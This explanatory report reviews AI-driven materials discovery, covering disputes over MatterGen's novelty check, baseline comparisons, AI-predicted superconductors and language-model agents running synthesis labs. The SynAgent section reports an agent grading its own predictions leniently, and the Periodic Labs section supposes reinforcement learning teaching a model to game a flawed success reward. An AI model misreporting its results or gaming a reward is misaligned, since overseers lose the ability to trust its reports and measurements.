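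Even if Zeni and colleagues are right about the composition, their novelty claim is weak. Tantalum and chromium form rutile oxides at every ratio from pure chromium oxide up to about 65% tantalum. Nobody had reported the exact ratio of one to two, but it lies inside this known range. Juelsholt accepts that a point in such a range can matter if its properties are unusually good. But the sample's are not. Its bulk modulus is 169 GPa, while the known Ta₁/₂Cr₁/₂O₂ has a bulk modulus of 181 GPa, which is closer to the requested value.

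He also argues, less convincingly, that a model that predicted stiffness well should have proposed the known compound instead. MatterGen may have generated that compound, but the team's filter discarded everything that matched the reference set, so the experiment could only have ended with something the software classified as new.

### Why the novelty check missed it

The disordered form of the known compound is in the reference set that Zeni and colleagues used to judge novelty, and three ordered versions, listed under the formula TaCrO₄, are in MatterGen's training data.

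Juelsholt suggests that the software failed to recognise the same structure when its axes pointed in different directions, but the supplement points to a simpler cause. The algorithm compares two ordered crystals only if their formulas are identical, so it never compared TaCr₂O₆ with TaCrO₄. For disordered entries, it allows the proportion of each element to differ by up to 10%. Tantalum fills a third of the metal sites in the prediction and half in the known compound, which is well outside that margin if the 10% is relative, as the supplement's example implies. If the proportions had matched, the check would probably have worked, because tantalum and chromium easily pass its test for elements that can replace each other.

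Zeni and colleagues had tested the algorithm on 24,256 ordered versions of 1,196 disordered crystals, and it made no mistakes. But they had generated each ordered version from its disordered parent, with the same proportions, so the test contained no case like this one. They acknowledge in the supplement that whether two proportions of the same mixture count as different materials is an open question, and they chose to treat them as different. Under that rule, a model can produce any number of "new" materials from one known mixture.

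Juelsholt did not contact Zeni and colleagues before publishing, and they do not appear to have published a reply. He checked the other publicly displayed MatterGen crystals and found no more that chemists had already reported, except for iron-based oxides that the team had described as probably disordered. Juelsholt (2025) presented the reanalysis at a seminar in November 2025, ten months after the *Nature* paper, and published the journal article five months later.

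### Comparing generative models with simpler methods

MatterGen scored higher than earlier generative models, but chemists were proposing crystals long before such models existed. In *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals*, Szymanski and Bartel (2025), who had both worked on the A-Lab paper, compared four generative models with two simple methods. One method put random elements into known structures and kept formulas whose charges balanced. The other, ion exchange, applied the older, stricter form of GNoME's element swapping to stable compounds, for example turning CaTiO₃ into SrZrO₃.

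They ran DFT on 500 crystals from each method, none of which were in the Materials Project. Only crystals on or below the hull counted as stable.

| Method | Stable | Median energy above the hull (eV per atom) | New structural framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ion exchange | 9.2% | 0.085 | 0% |
| Random elements in known structures | 1.4% | 0.409 | 0% |
| MatterGen | 3.0% | 0.188 | 7.2% |
| CrystaLLM (a language model that writes crystal files) | 2.4% | 0.442 | 1.0% |
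| FTCP | 2.0% | 0.205 | 1.8% |
| CDVAE | 1.8% | 0.207 | 8.2% |

Ion exchange produced three times as many stable crystals as MatterGen, but a smaller share of its outputs were new (72% against 92%). About 6.7% of ion exchange's outputs were both new and stable, against 2.8% of MatterGen's, which reduces its advantage to 2.4 times.

MatterGen's 3% is far below the 39% in *Nature*, mainly because the limit was stricter. When Szymanski and Bartel also allowed 0.1 eV per atom, the generative models reached between 11% and 20%, and ion exchange reached 58%. Most of the remaining gap comes from training data. Szymanski and Bartel retrained MatterGen on 45,231 crystals from the Materials Project so that all the models had similar training data, and a version trained on that smaller set scored 22% in Zeni and colleagues' tests. With the full training set, MatterGen's rate under the strict limit rose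 from 3.0% to 5.4%, still well below ion exchange.

Zeni and colleagues had run their own comparison, in which each method explored chosen combinations of elements. Element swapping roughly matched or beat MatterGen at finding crystals on the hull with three or four elements. MatterGen did better with five elements, using about 10,000 attempts compared with 70,000 for swapping. Few five-element crystals are known, so swapping has fewer structures to copy.

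The generative models add structural variety. Ion exchange can only reuse known frameworks, whereas about one in 14 of MatterGen's crystals fitted no framework in a standard catalogue. None of the 91 new frameworks from all the models was stable, but the sample is too small to show that new frameworks are less likely to be stable. With no successes in 91 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, which is close to the rate for MatterGen's other crystals.

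Generative models may also help when a user wants a particular property. Szymanski and Bartel did not test MatterGen on this, but they used FTCP to generate crystals with a band gap (the energy needed to free an electron so that it can carry current) near 3 eV. FTCP came within 0.5 eV in 61% of cases, compared with 37% for ion exchange, but only 3% of its crystals were stable, compared with 15% for ion exchange. When the target was a stiffness of at least 300 GPa, FTCP succeeded in 9% of cases. Placing random elements in known structures and then filtering with a property-predicting network succeeded in 15%. Few known crystals are that stiff, so FTCP had few examples to learn from.

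Szymanski and Bartel define "new" more loosely than Zeni and colleagues do. They require only that a crystal be absent from the Materials Project, which has no disordered compounds, so some of the new crystals in every row of the table may be ordered versions of known mixtures. When they repeated the novelty check against Alexandria and the ICSD, the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

### Repeats in the test data

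The data sets used to compare these models have faults too. *All that structure matches does not glitter* (Martirossyan, Egg and colleagues, 2025) examines three common ones for a related task, predicting a crystal's structure from its chemical formula. In carbon-24, a collection of carbon structures, only about 40% of the entries are unique.

Researchers normally train a model on one part of a data set and test it on the rest. If the same structure appears in both parts, the model can get the answer right by remembering it. Structures repeated within the test part are also counted several times. The problem with the other two sets is that they contain many compounds that can take more than one structure. After a random split, a model may have seen one structure of a compound in training and face another in the test. Martirossyan and colleagues recommend keeping all the structures of a compound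 in the same part, and have published corrected data sets and new measures of success.

Szymanski and Bartel trained their models on one of these two sets, MP-20, which contains 45,231 crystals. How MP-20 is split does not affect the stability rates in the table, because those rates come from DFT calculations on each of the 500 crystals, not from comparisons with held-out answers.

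## Superconductors predicted by AI and confirmed by measurement

Microsoft's team measured the stiffness of MatterGen's one successful sample, but chemists still dispute what the sample was. Superconductors offer a cleaner test of a predicted property. Below a critical temperature, they carry current without resistance and expel magnetic fields. The magnetic effect, called shielding, shows how much of the sample superconducts, which matters because a thin thread of impurity can be enough to make the resistance vanish. In two recent projects, software picked out likely superconductors, and physicists then made and measured them.

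### ElementsClaw

*Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery* (Li, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ElementsClaw, a language-model agent from Renmin University of China, Alibaba's DAMO Academy and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. The agent calls on specialised versions of Elements, a billion-parameter model trained on 125 million atomic structures. One version predicts critical temperatures, another classifies compounds as superconductors or not, a third estimates the energy above the hull, and a fourth generates a structure for a given formula.

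The agent started with about 72,000 crystals from a database of experimental structures and a collection of kagome crystals, in which some of the atoms form a lattice of triangles joined at their corners. The network predicted a critical temperature above 4 kelvin (K) for 1,524 of them. The language model GPT-5 then read the literature on each one to find out whether anyone had tested it. After people checked the results, the team counted 158 known superconductors, 385 compounds known not to superconduct, and 981 without a clear answer.

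This literature search is useful in itself. Cheetham and Seshadri had wanted software that would connect GNoME's predictions to the literature. Here, three passes by the language model found 154 of the 158 superconductors. SuperCon3D, a standard database, lacked 66 of the 158. The model missed some superconductors because the database and the papers described the same crystal with different unit cells.

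The agent next trained the classifier on the 543 compounds with known answers, a step Li and colleagues call "self-evolution". Of the materials projects described so far, this comes closest to AI doing AI research. But fine-tuning an existing network on a few hundred examples is routine, and people steered the agent through a long conversation. At one point a user asked which element scored best in combination with zirconium, and the agent answered rhenium, based on two compounds. All eight compositions the team later melted contain rhenium together with zirconium, hafnium or both.

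The four superconductors that the team announced came by different routes:

- Hf₂₁Re₂₅ was already in the database of experimental structures, but the superconductivity databases did not list it. Its critical temperature is 2.5 K.
- HfZrRe₄ came from the structure generator, which worked through combinations of hafnium, zirconium and rhenium. It superconducts below 5.9 K.
- Zr₄VRe₇ is on GNoME's list with a structure shaped like a rectangular box. ElementsClaw predicted a hexagonal structure of lower energy, and the sample was hexagonal. It superconducts below 3.5 K.
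- Zr₃ScRe₈ came from a screen of 2.4 million crystals, which took 28 GPU-hours and produced the 68,000 candidates. The team searched these for relatives of the compounds that had already worked. Its 6.5 K is the highest of the four.

Lihong Wang made the samples under the supervision of the physicist Shifeng Jin, although some AI agents can run laboratory equipment themselves. For each sample, Wang melted a pellet of the pure elements at least eight times with an electric arc. For Hf₂₁Re₂₅, mixing the elements in the compound's exact ratio also produced HfRe₂, which is itself a superconductor, so the team tried five other ratios until one suppressed the HfRe₂.

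Six of the eight compositions superconducted: the four above, plus HfZr₃Re₈ at 5.9 K and Hf₃ZrRe₈ at 5.7 K. HfZrRe was a control that the software predicted would be unstable, and it did separate into more than one compound. Zr₂VRe₃ was a failed prediction. The network had predicted that it would superconduct at 11 K, and conventional calculations taking about two days had also suggested that it would superconduct. The compound formed as intended, but its shielding was under 1%, and the weak signal probably came from an impurity. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to vanadium's magnetism, which their training data leave out.

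The evidence varies in strength across the six successes, with shielding ranging from 94% to 3%. The lowest figure probably belongs to Hf₂₁Re₂₅, whose resistance reaches zero only at 2.0 K.

### How the team measured accuracy

Li and colleagues report an average error of about 1 K in predicted critical temperatures. This is the network's error relative to critical temperatures calculated with DFT, so it does not include the error of the calculations themselves. A Chinese news report by 赵 (2026), *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性*, also gives the figure, but without explaining it.

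Errors against measured temperatures are much larger. The paper's supplement lists predicted and measured critical temperatures for the 66 superconductors missing from SuperCon3D. The average error in that list is 5.2 K, while the measured temperatures average 6.7 K. For one form of molybdenum nitride, the network predicted 34 K and the measured value is 5 K. The list exaggerates the network's general error because it includes only compounds with predictions above 4 K, which favours overestimates. However, the team used the same cut-off to choose the 68,000 candidates, so their predictions should have the same bias.

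The classifier's reported score is 0.996, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen superconductor above a randomly chosen non-superconductor. Li and colleagues describe the test examples as held out from training, but the test set contains 155 superconductors and the project started with only 158. Unless the supplement mislabels the data, the test must have reused nearly all the superconductors that the classifier had trained on, so the score is weak evidence of how well it classifies compounds it has not seen.

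### Two superconductors below 1 K

The other project belongs to SuperC, a consortium led from Aalto University in Finland. Its members used machine learning, followed by slower physics calculations, to screen a family of kagome compounds with three kinds of atom in the ratio 1:3:2. Albu Mustaf, Sajilesh and colleagues then made two of them, as described in *Machine Learning-Guided Discovery of Kagome Superconductors YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2* (2025). YRu₃B₂ superconducts below 0.81 K and LuRu₃B₂ below 0.95 K. Magnetic, electrical and heat-capacity measurements confirm this, and the shielding is close to 100% and 90% respectively.

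Strictly, the screen predicted only YRu₃B₂. It passed over LuRu₃B₂ because the calculated vibrations suggested that the crystal would distort, and the researchers came back to LuRu₃B₂ later.

Both projects overestimated the critical temperature of every compound for which a specific prediction can be set beside a measurement.

| Compound | Predicted (K) | Measured (K) |
|---|---|---|
| Zr₂VRe₃ | 11.1 | No bulk superconductivity |
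| Zr₃ScRe₈ | Above 9 | 6.5 |
| Hf₂₁Re₂₅ | 6.9 | 2.5 |
| LuRu₃B₂ | 3.3 | 0.95 |
| YRu₃B₂ | 6.8 in the screen, 1.9 after finer calculation | 0.81 |

(The introduction to the SuperC paper attaches the refined predictions to the wrong compounds. The table follows the detailed calculation.)

The physics makes large errors likely. In ordinary superconductors, vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs, and physicists estimate the critical temperature T from

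T = (ω / 1.2) × exp[−1.04(1 + λ) / (λ − μ*(1 + 0.62λ))]

where ω is an average vibration frequency expressed as a temperature, λ is the strength of the coupling between electrons and vibrations, and μ* represents the repulsion between electrons. Because λ and μ* sit inside an exponential, small errors in them grow. Physicists usually pick μ* from a conventional range of 0.10 to 0.15 instead of calculating it. For YRu₃B₂, with λ = 0.477, moving μ* from 0.10 to 0.14 lowers the prediction from 1.88 K to about 0.87 K, close to the measured value. LuRu₃B₂ would need 0.17, which is outside the usual range.

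Two other papers independently reported superconductivity in YRu₃B₂ in December 2025, a confirmation that the A-Lab and MatterGen results lacked. Winiarski, Walczak and colleagues (2025), in *YRu3B2*, found a critical temperature of 0.63 to 0.7 K while following up a separate machine-learning study that had predicted 2.1 K. *Bulk superconductivity in the kagome metal YRu3B2* (2025) reports 0.7 K. That group had classified the family by simple chemical measures such as electronegativity, so machine learning was probably not the only way to find this compound.

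### How much of an advance

All of these compounds have close relatives that physicists already knew to superconduct. HfZrRe₄ is ZrRe₂ with half of the zirconium replaced by hafnium, and Zr₃ScRe₈ is ZrRe₂ with a quarter replaced by scandium. In *Weakly Coupled Type-II Superconductivity in a Laves compound ZrRe2*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had measured a critical temperature of 6.2 K for ZrRe₂ from its magnetism and 6.4 K from the onset of its resistance drop. Zr₃ScRe₈, the best of the AI's finds, has values of 6.5 and 6.8 K, an improvement of 0.3 to 0.4 K. Jin, who supervised the ElementsClaw syntheses, also co-wrote the ZrRe₂ paper, so the laboratory knew this family of compounds well.

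The three compounds of hafnium, zirconium and rhenium may not be distinct materials, because hafnium and zirconium readily share sites. Their critical temperatures are 5.7, 5.9 and 5.9 K at hafnium shares of 75%, 50% and 25%, compared with 6.2 K for pure ZrRe₂. A simple mixture of the two metals would show a similar trend. Li and colleagues assign Zr₃ScRe₈ a different hexagonal symmetry from ZrRe₂. But they do not report trying to fit its diffraction pattern using the ZrRe₂ structure with mixed metals, which is the kind of check that Leeman and colleagues asked for after the A-Lab paper.

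The SuperC compounds superconduct at lower temperatures than most of their known relatives. LaRu₃Si₂ superconducts at about 7 K, YRu₃Si₂ at 3.4 K and ThRu₃B₂ at 1.6 to 1.8 K. In 1980 physicists reported superconductivity at 1.4 to 1.5 K in ThRu₃B₂ with half of the thorium replaced by yttrium. Replacing all of the thorium gives YRu₃B₂.

None of these materials comes near the highest critical temperature reached at ordinary pressure. *Llevamos más de un siglo soñando con transportar electricidad sin perder energía* (Parolari, 2026) reports that the University of Houston reached 151 K in 2026, 23 times the critical temperature of Zr₃ScRe₈, and beat a record that had stood for 33 years. AZoM's *New Mercury Based Material Achieves Highest Temperature for Zero Resistance* (2026) gives the previous record as −220 °F, or about 133 K. ElementsClaw could hardly have found such a mercury-based material,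 because its rules flag mercury as toxic and the user had the agent remove toxic compounds. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that DFT handles copper-oxide superconductors badly, and the previous record holder was one of these.

Physicists had also predicted superconductors successfully before machine learning. Albu Mustaf and colleagues point out that calculations correctly identified the hydrogen-rich compounds that hold the overall temperature record, though only under enormous pressure. The networks make prediction faster. Li and colleagues estimate that a standard calculation for one compound takes about two days, while their networks take under two seconds.

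### What four samples say about 68,000 candidates

Only one of the four confirmed compounds, Zr₃ScRe₈, came from the screen that produced the 68,000 candidates in the ElementsClaw paper. The abstract mentions the compounds and the candidates together, so readers could easily mistake the four for a sample of that list.

If the team had drawn four entries at random and all four had superconducted, the list could still have been only 47% right, since such a list would give that result one time in 20 (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). By the same reasoning, one success from a single random draw allows a list that is only 5% right. But the team chose Zr₃ScRe₈ because it resembled compounds they had just measured, in a family where superconductivity is common. Its success shows that the software can identify a superconductor similar to known ones, and is almost no evidence about the thousands of candidates with other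 chemistry.

The literature search gives a better estimate. Of the 543 compounds that have a predicted critical temperature above 4 K and are already known to superconduct or not, 158 (29%) do. The share rises from 16% among those with the lowest predicted temperatures to 72% among those above 15 K, so the predictions are useful for ranking. If 29% held for the whole list, it would contain about 20,000 superconductors and 48,000 false positives. The classifier should have removed some of the false positives, though its test was too flawed to show how many. But many of the crystals, including GNoME's, exist only as calculations, so chemists may be unable to make them in the predicted form.

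Even 20,000 would be a large number, since Li and colleagues count only about 2,000 ordered crystals in SuperCon, the main superconductor database, after decades of work. To check that number, a laboratory could draw 30 candidates at random, try to make them all and publish every result. If 15 superconducted, the true share of candidates that superconduct would probably lie between 31% and 69%. The test would need less than four times as many compositions as Wang melted, although some would require harder methods than an arc furnace. DAMO Academy has opened its predictions for all 2.4 million crystals to researchers, so an independent laboratory could run the test.

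## Language-model agents that run synthesis experiments

In the ElementsClaw project, a language model helped pick likely superconductors, and a person then melted the samples. Other laboratories have connected language models more directly to their equipment. The model chooses the next experiment, robots do most or all of the work, and the measurements go back to the model. These are still self-driving laboratories, but a general model has replaced the specialised algorithm that used to make the choices.

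### What fixed optimizers leave out

Most self-driving laboratories choose experiments by Bayesian optimization. Software fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to estimate an expected score and an uncertainty for every untried recipe. A common rule adds the two numbers and picks the recipe with the highest total. A recipe with an expected score of 4 and an uncertainty of 3 totals 7, so it is tried before one with a score of 5 and an uncertainty of 1, which totals 6, because it could turn out much better.

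Optimization works well once someone has reduced the aim to a number. Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, point out that the optimizer receives only that number, even when the laboratory has also recorded microscope images and full diffraction patterns. It also can't explain its choices or state what the results have established.

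People therefore supply the missing judgment. Chang, Amsler and colleagues (2026) at Cornell University built this into the system they describe in *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning*. The system heats thin oxide films with a laser and searches for the conditions under which particular crystals form. The optimizer works through a list of possible crystals, and an expert watches the data and changes the list during the run, for example by removing one that probably can't form.

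A language model can take over some of this. It has learned a lot of chemistry from its training text, accepts images as well as numbers, and can write a hypothesis, propose a test and revise the hypothesis afterwards. ARROWS3, the A-Lab's search algorithm from 2023, also changed its plans when a recipe failed, but always by the same rule about which pairs of powders react. But language models can rely too heavily on a plausible idea. Takahara and colleagues cite simulated experiments in which models stuck to their early choices or prior assumptions.

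### The search for lithium chloride conductors

The team that built the A-Lab has since built a version inside a glovebox, a sealed cabinet filled with nitrogen, for materials that air or moisture would ruin. Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026) used it to look for solid battery electrolytes that conduct lithium ions well (*Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory for Air-Sensitive Lithium Halide Spinel*).

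People set the goal. They chose chlorides with the spinel structure, whose formulas are close to Li₂MCl₄, where M is one or more metals, and supplied 21 metal chlorides covering 19 metals. They also designed the first 77 samples, mostly from combinations that chemists had already reported, to test the equipment and give the agents some data. After that, agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5 designed most of the experiments:

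- The abnormality-detection agent looks for samples with surprising results, proposes a reason and designs an experiment to test it. It can change both the composition and the furnace temperature.
- The pattern-finding agent looks for trends across many samples and proposes compositions that extend them. A formula based on the melting points of the powders sets the temperature.
- A variant of the pattern-finding agent, which replaced the original after sample 289, picks from 40 compositions that a Bayesian optimizer has shortlisted.

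Fei and colleagues brought the optimizer back to use alongside the language model because the model had trouble learning from a growing number of results. Language models and optimizers can therefore complement each other.

Between 3 November and 26 December 2025, the laboratory made 352 samples, 263 designed by the agents and 89 by people. A sample counted as a success if it was more than 80% spinel, had no large unexplained diffraction peak, and had an ionic conductivity above 0.05 millisiemens per centimetre (mS/cm). None of the initial human-designed samples met this standard, though most were made to test the system.

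The agents' success rate rose from 1.33% in their first 75 samples to 5.33% in their last 75. Fei and colleagues describe this as a fourfold improvement, but the rise was from one success to four. If the agents had learned nothing and the five successes had fallen at random among the 150 samples, at least four would have landed in the last 75 about 18% of the time. The agents may well have improved, but five successes are too few to show it.

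The best sample, Li₁.₄₅Mn₀.₄₅Sc₀.₅₅Cl₄, reached 0.144 mS/cm. People had put a nearly identical composition in the initial set, heated it at 450 °C and measured only 0.046 mS/cm. The abnormality-detection agent identified an incomplete reaction and raised the temperature to 500 °C and then 550 °C. Most chemists would have done the same, but here no person had to notice the problem. Solid electrolytes usually need about 1 mS/cm to be competitive, roughly seven times what this sample reached.

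Another composition, with manganese, iron, yttrium and indium, reached 0.136 mS/cm. Its diffraction patterns kept showing 15% to 30% Li₃YCl₆ or Li₃InCl₆, both known fast conductors. The agent suspected that this impurity caused part of the high conductivity. But its instructions were to make spinels, so the agents ran more experiments to try to remove the impurity, and they never managed it without losing the conductivity. Fei and colleagues conclude that the conductivity probably comes from the impurity. A chemist in charge of the project could have asked whether the spinel was still worth pursuing, but the agents' instructions didn't allow for that.

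The agents reasoned best on a question about vacancies, the empty sites that let lithium move. Li₂FeCl₄ conducted at 0.011 mS/cm, and a version with some indium and less lithium conducted at 0.027. The abnormality-detection agent identified two possible explanations for the gain, the vacancies or an undetected indium compound. To test this, it removed the indium and kept the vacancies by adding extra iron. The resulting Li₁.₈Fe₁.₁Cl₄ conducted at 0.043. The pattern-finding agent then tried the same change with manganese, and the conductivity rose about 31 times, from 0.0006 to 0.0175 mS/cm.

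This is a well-designed control experiment, but the rule was not new to science. Chemists reported a similar compound, Li₁.₆Mn₁.₂Cl₄, in 1984. Fei and colleagues say that the agents rediscovered the rule independently by reasoning from the data. This is hard to establish because GPT-5 could have learned the idea from its training text, and about a fifth of the factual claims in the agents' justifications relied on outside knowledge. Eight of the samples that people designed also had excess metal, an approach taken from recent papers, so the agents may have seen it in their own data. Some of the mixtures of four or five metals are probably new compositions, but they are variations within a known family.

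During the campaign, people also wrote the rules that screened every proposal. One rule capped the furnace temperature, because evaporating chlorides could poison the system that purifies the glovebox's nitrogen. Another rationed scandium chloride, which is expensive, and stopped the pattern-finding agents from using scandium at all. People also sealed each diffraction sample under plastic film and carried it to the instrument, loaded powder into the conductivity cell, and cleaned the crucibles with water and a steel scrubber. They corrected 13 conductivity values that the software had got wrong or replaced with a default, and changed the settings for analysing diffraction patterns after the first two batches.

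When people later checked every diffraction pattern, they found that the software had identified the major compounds correctly but had sometimes missed minor impurities, which is better than the A-Lab's record in 2023. Disorder was still a problem, because the agents often attributed differences in conductivity to how the metals were arranged over their sites, and the laboratory had no instrument that could check this.

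### SynAgent's 18 runs on a known battery material

SynAgent, which Takahara and colleagues built at the University of Tokyo, had a much simpler task and was more fully automated. It grew thin films of lithium cobalt oxide (LiCoO₂), a standard battery cathode, and took X-ray patterns and electron microscope images of each one. People chose the material, fixed the gas pressure, power and growth time, and let the agent vary only the temperature, from 200 to 750 °C in steps of 10 °C. They also chose the score, the ratio of two diffraction peaks. A high ratio means lithium and cobalt have formed well-ordered alternating layers.

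The agent, which uses OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had to predict the ratio before each run. It alternated between temperatures at which it expected success and temperatures at which it expected failure. Testing expected failures is useful because a claim about where a process works also implies where it doesn't, and a model that tests only where it expects success may never find its mistakes. After each run, the agent compared the result with its prediction and rewrote a document stating its current understanding.

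These are six of the 18 runs:

| Run | Temperature (°C) | Agent expected | Predicted ratio | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | Success | 8.0 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 700 | Failure | 0.001 | 35.6 |
| 10 | 650 | Failure | 0.2 | 54.9 |
| 13 | 670 | Success | 58.0 | 61.6 |
| 14 | 750 | Failure | 34.0 | 40.9 |
| 18 | 630 | Failure | 2.0 | 0.001 |

The agent first assumed that 600 °C would be nearly ideal. When that film failed, it guessed that the heat was driving off lithium and that the best temperature was lower. It then tested 700 °C, expecting a worse film, and got a good one, so it dropped that explanation and proposed a threshold between 600 and 700 °C. After run 10 it lowered its estimate of the threshold, and by the end it had placed it between 630 and 650 °C. The best films grew at 650 to 690 °C, with the highest ratio at 670 °C, and those grown at 700 to 750 °C were good but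 less ordered.

Takahara and colleagues count 15 of the agent's 18 predictions as correct, but this overstates how well it predicts. The agent learned far more from the three wrong predictions, and many of the correct ones were safe, such as success at 710 °C after success at 700 °C. The agent also graded its own predictions leniently. It predicted a failure at 750 °C, measured 40.9, and counted the prediction as correct, although 34.9 at 730 °C had counted as a success. According to the paper, the largest error among the predictions counted as correct was a factor of eight, at 400 °C. But the paper's list of runs shows that the prediction at 630 °C was too high by a factor of 2,000, although the predicted and measured values both mean a failed film.

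Both of the large advances came from runs that the agent expected to fail, which supports the method. But the agent was slow to use what it had learned. After run 2 it wrote that it needed to find the transition between 600 and 700 °C, but it did seven runs elsewhere before trying 650 °C. Testing the midpoint immediately would have found the better films on run 3. Eighteen evenly spaced temperatures would have been about 32 °C apart, so at least one would have fallen between 650 and 690 °C without any reasoning.

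An earlier campaign on the same equipment, with the same temperatures and the same score, had already found the best conditions for this system by Bayesian optimization. Takahara and colleagues did not run the agent and Bayesian optimization side by side, so nobody knows which is faster. The agent tried each temperature only once. Takahara and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between the films grown at 650 to 690 °C, whose ratios range from 55 to 62, may be ordinary variation between runs, so 670 °C may not be the true optimum.

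SynAgent's main contribution is its written account and its data analysis. It was given no analysis software, so after the first run it wrote a program to calculate the ratio of the peaks. It then noticed bright particles in the microscope image and wrote another program to count and measure them. The particles distinguished two kinds of failed film that look the same by X-ray diffraction. Films grown at 250 to 320 °C were nearly featureless, while those grown at 400 to 630 °C had particles over 4% to 6% of the surface. The agent first treated the particles as a sign of failure, but dropped this interpretation when the excellent film grown at 650 °C had them too. It could not determine what they were made of and listed this as an open question in its written account.

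### Periodic Labs and the missing failures

Periodic Labs wants to train language models on results like these. Its founders are Liam Fedus, who led post-training at OpenAI and helped create ChatGPT, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led materials and chemistry research at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the GNoME and A-Lab papers. Cubuk is now co-chief executive, according to Physics Today's *Ekin Dogus Cubuk runs a startup to accelerate physics R&D using AI* (2026). The company started with $300 million from investors led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its first laboratory, in Menlo Park, California, mixes and heats powders as the A-Lab does.

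In The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*, an interview conducted by one of the investors, the founders of Periodic Labs gave three reasons for building a laboratory: published data are noisy, published work omits failures, and a model that can't run experiments can't correct itself. As an example of the noise, Fedus described a physical property whose values in the literature differ by many orders of magnitude. a16z's announcement, *Investing in Periodic Labs*, adds that measured formation energies, which show how stable a compound is, are too noisy to train good predictive models on.

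The missing failures can hide how reliable a recipe is. Suppose chemists try recipe A 100 times with an 80% success rate and recipe B 800 times with a 10% success rate. If they publish only successes, each recipe appears in 80 papers. A model trained on those papers couldn't tell that A is eight times as reliable, because the number of papers depends on both how well a recipe works and how often people try it. A laboratory that records every attempt avoids this problem. The A-Lab's software, for example, learned from failed recipes which intermediates to avoid.

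Recorded failures can mislead too, because they show only that one recipe failed in one laboratory. The scandium spinel looked mediocre at 450 °C but was the best material in its campaign at a higher temperature, and two of the A-Lab's failed targets formed when people heated or reground them differently. Fedus partly accepts this when he distinguishes a valid negative result from careless work. A useful record of failures must therefore include what the experimenters were trying to do and exactly how they did it. According to 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology publication, Periodic first tried to capture these details by having its scientists wear cameras. The scientists disliked the cameras, so the company switched to voice notes and uploaded notebooks.

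Periodic plans to use the results of its experiments as the reward in reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Models already learn mathematics and programming this way, because a computer can check the answers. Cubuk argued that a physical measurement is hard to cheat. That is true of measuring a critical temperature, but much less true of identifying which compound was made, as the dispute over the A-Lab's identifications showed. If software like the A-Lab's provided the reward, training could teach a model to propose samples that the software wrongly counts as successes.

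The plan therefore depends on reading X-ray diffraction patterns well. Periodic released its first model, Periodic Neon, in mid-September 2026. The model has about a trillion parameters, and the company trained it further on data from its own laboratory to interpret these patterns. On Periodic's own benchmark, it scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Part of the lead may come from familiarity, if the benchmark uses patterns from the same instruments and kinds of sample as the training data. The disputed A-Lab patterns would be a harder test, because known compounds often explained them equally well.

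Fedus said that almost as soon as Periodic's small laboratory started working, it produced more data than the company's scientists could interpret. Leeman and colleagues had already warned that human analysis could hold back robotic laboratories. A better model would relieve this bottleneck, at least for the patterns it analyzes correctly.

In *Taking the Bitter Lesson Seriously*, Periodic researcher Pandey argues that agents running AI experiments soon use up the available chips, so AI can't keep improving itself through better algorithms alone. Pandey thinks AI would first have to speed up the physical science behind chips and energy. On this view, AI progress depends partly on materials research, whether or not that research helps to forecast AI progress.

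### Daily running, breakdowns and repair

*Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes a night at the Berkeley A-Lab. The robots can't always recover by themselves when a rack jams, a sample spills or a powder runs out, so the system sends a graduate student an email and a Slack message. The student can log in from bed, look through the cameras and try to fix the fault. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so the robots could press its start button.

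Sisson reports that the laboratory works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but the laboratory's sample counts don't support a ratio that large. At a hundredth of the 2023 campaign's daily rate, a chemist would make one recipe every five days, which is very slow with a furnace that holds eight crucibles. The laboratory's average over a year and a half was lower than the campaign's, at about 4.5 samples a day. Sisson's figure may refer to something other than samples, such as how quickly the laboratory plans its next experiment after a result.

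The glovebox version averaged 6.6 samples a day. Its robots need about 19 minutes to weigh out the powders for a sample, 20 to mix them, and 37 to grind the product and prepare it for the diffractometer. Heating takes 21 hours, including slow warming and cooling. Two furnaces with six places each could handle nearly 14 samples a day, so the laboratory ran at about half its furnace capacity. Samples can share a furnace only if they need the same heating programme, and manual steps may also have slowed the work. A faster or more capable language model would not shorten the heating time, so it could help only by choosing better samples.

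Changing what a self-driving laboratory does takes more human work than keeping it running. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (November 2026) point out that existing laboratories of this kind can run only the procedures built into them, and that specialists have to add new instruments and write the software for them. Their system gives this job to agents. A user supplies a goal, photographs of the room and a list of the equipment. The agents build a simulated copy of the laboratory, practise in it, and then refine delicate movements on the real robots using cameras and force sensors.

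In the main test, the system made cadmium sulfide quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow when light hits them, in a 96-well plate. It wrote a 236-command program for a liquid-handling robot, and an arm then moved the plate to a sealing machine and an optical reader in 19 stages. The brightest wells were in the rows with the highest pH, so the best conditions may lie beyond the range tested. The recipe used known ingredients, but it was new for the agents to connect the machines themselves.

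People still provided the starting information and approved the plan before the robots started. The agents were also too slow to control the robots throughout a chemical procedure, because they stopped to reason after each action. Once the agents found a sequence that worked, they saved it as a script with fixed steps and sensor checks. The language model ran again only when something happened that the script didn't cover.

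## Material Discovery Bench: frontier models search for a chip material

The agents at Berkeley and Tokyo chose experiments for machines that people had already set up around one kind of material. Material Discovery Bench, which the San Francisco start-up Discovered Materials released on 10 August 2026, leaves much more to the model. The model has to find new materials for stacked computer chips by running simulations, then write a recipe for making each one. The company tested seven general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese firm Moonshot. Companies use such models to write software and run AI experiments, so the benchmark bears more directly on AI research than GNoME, whose networks could only predict energies.

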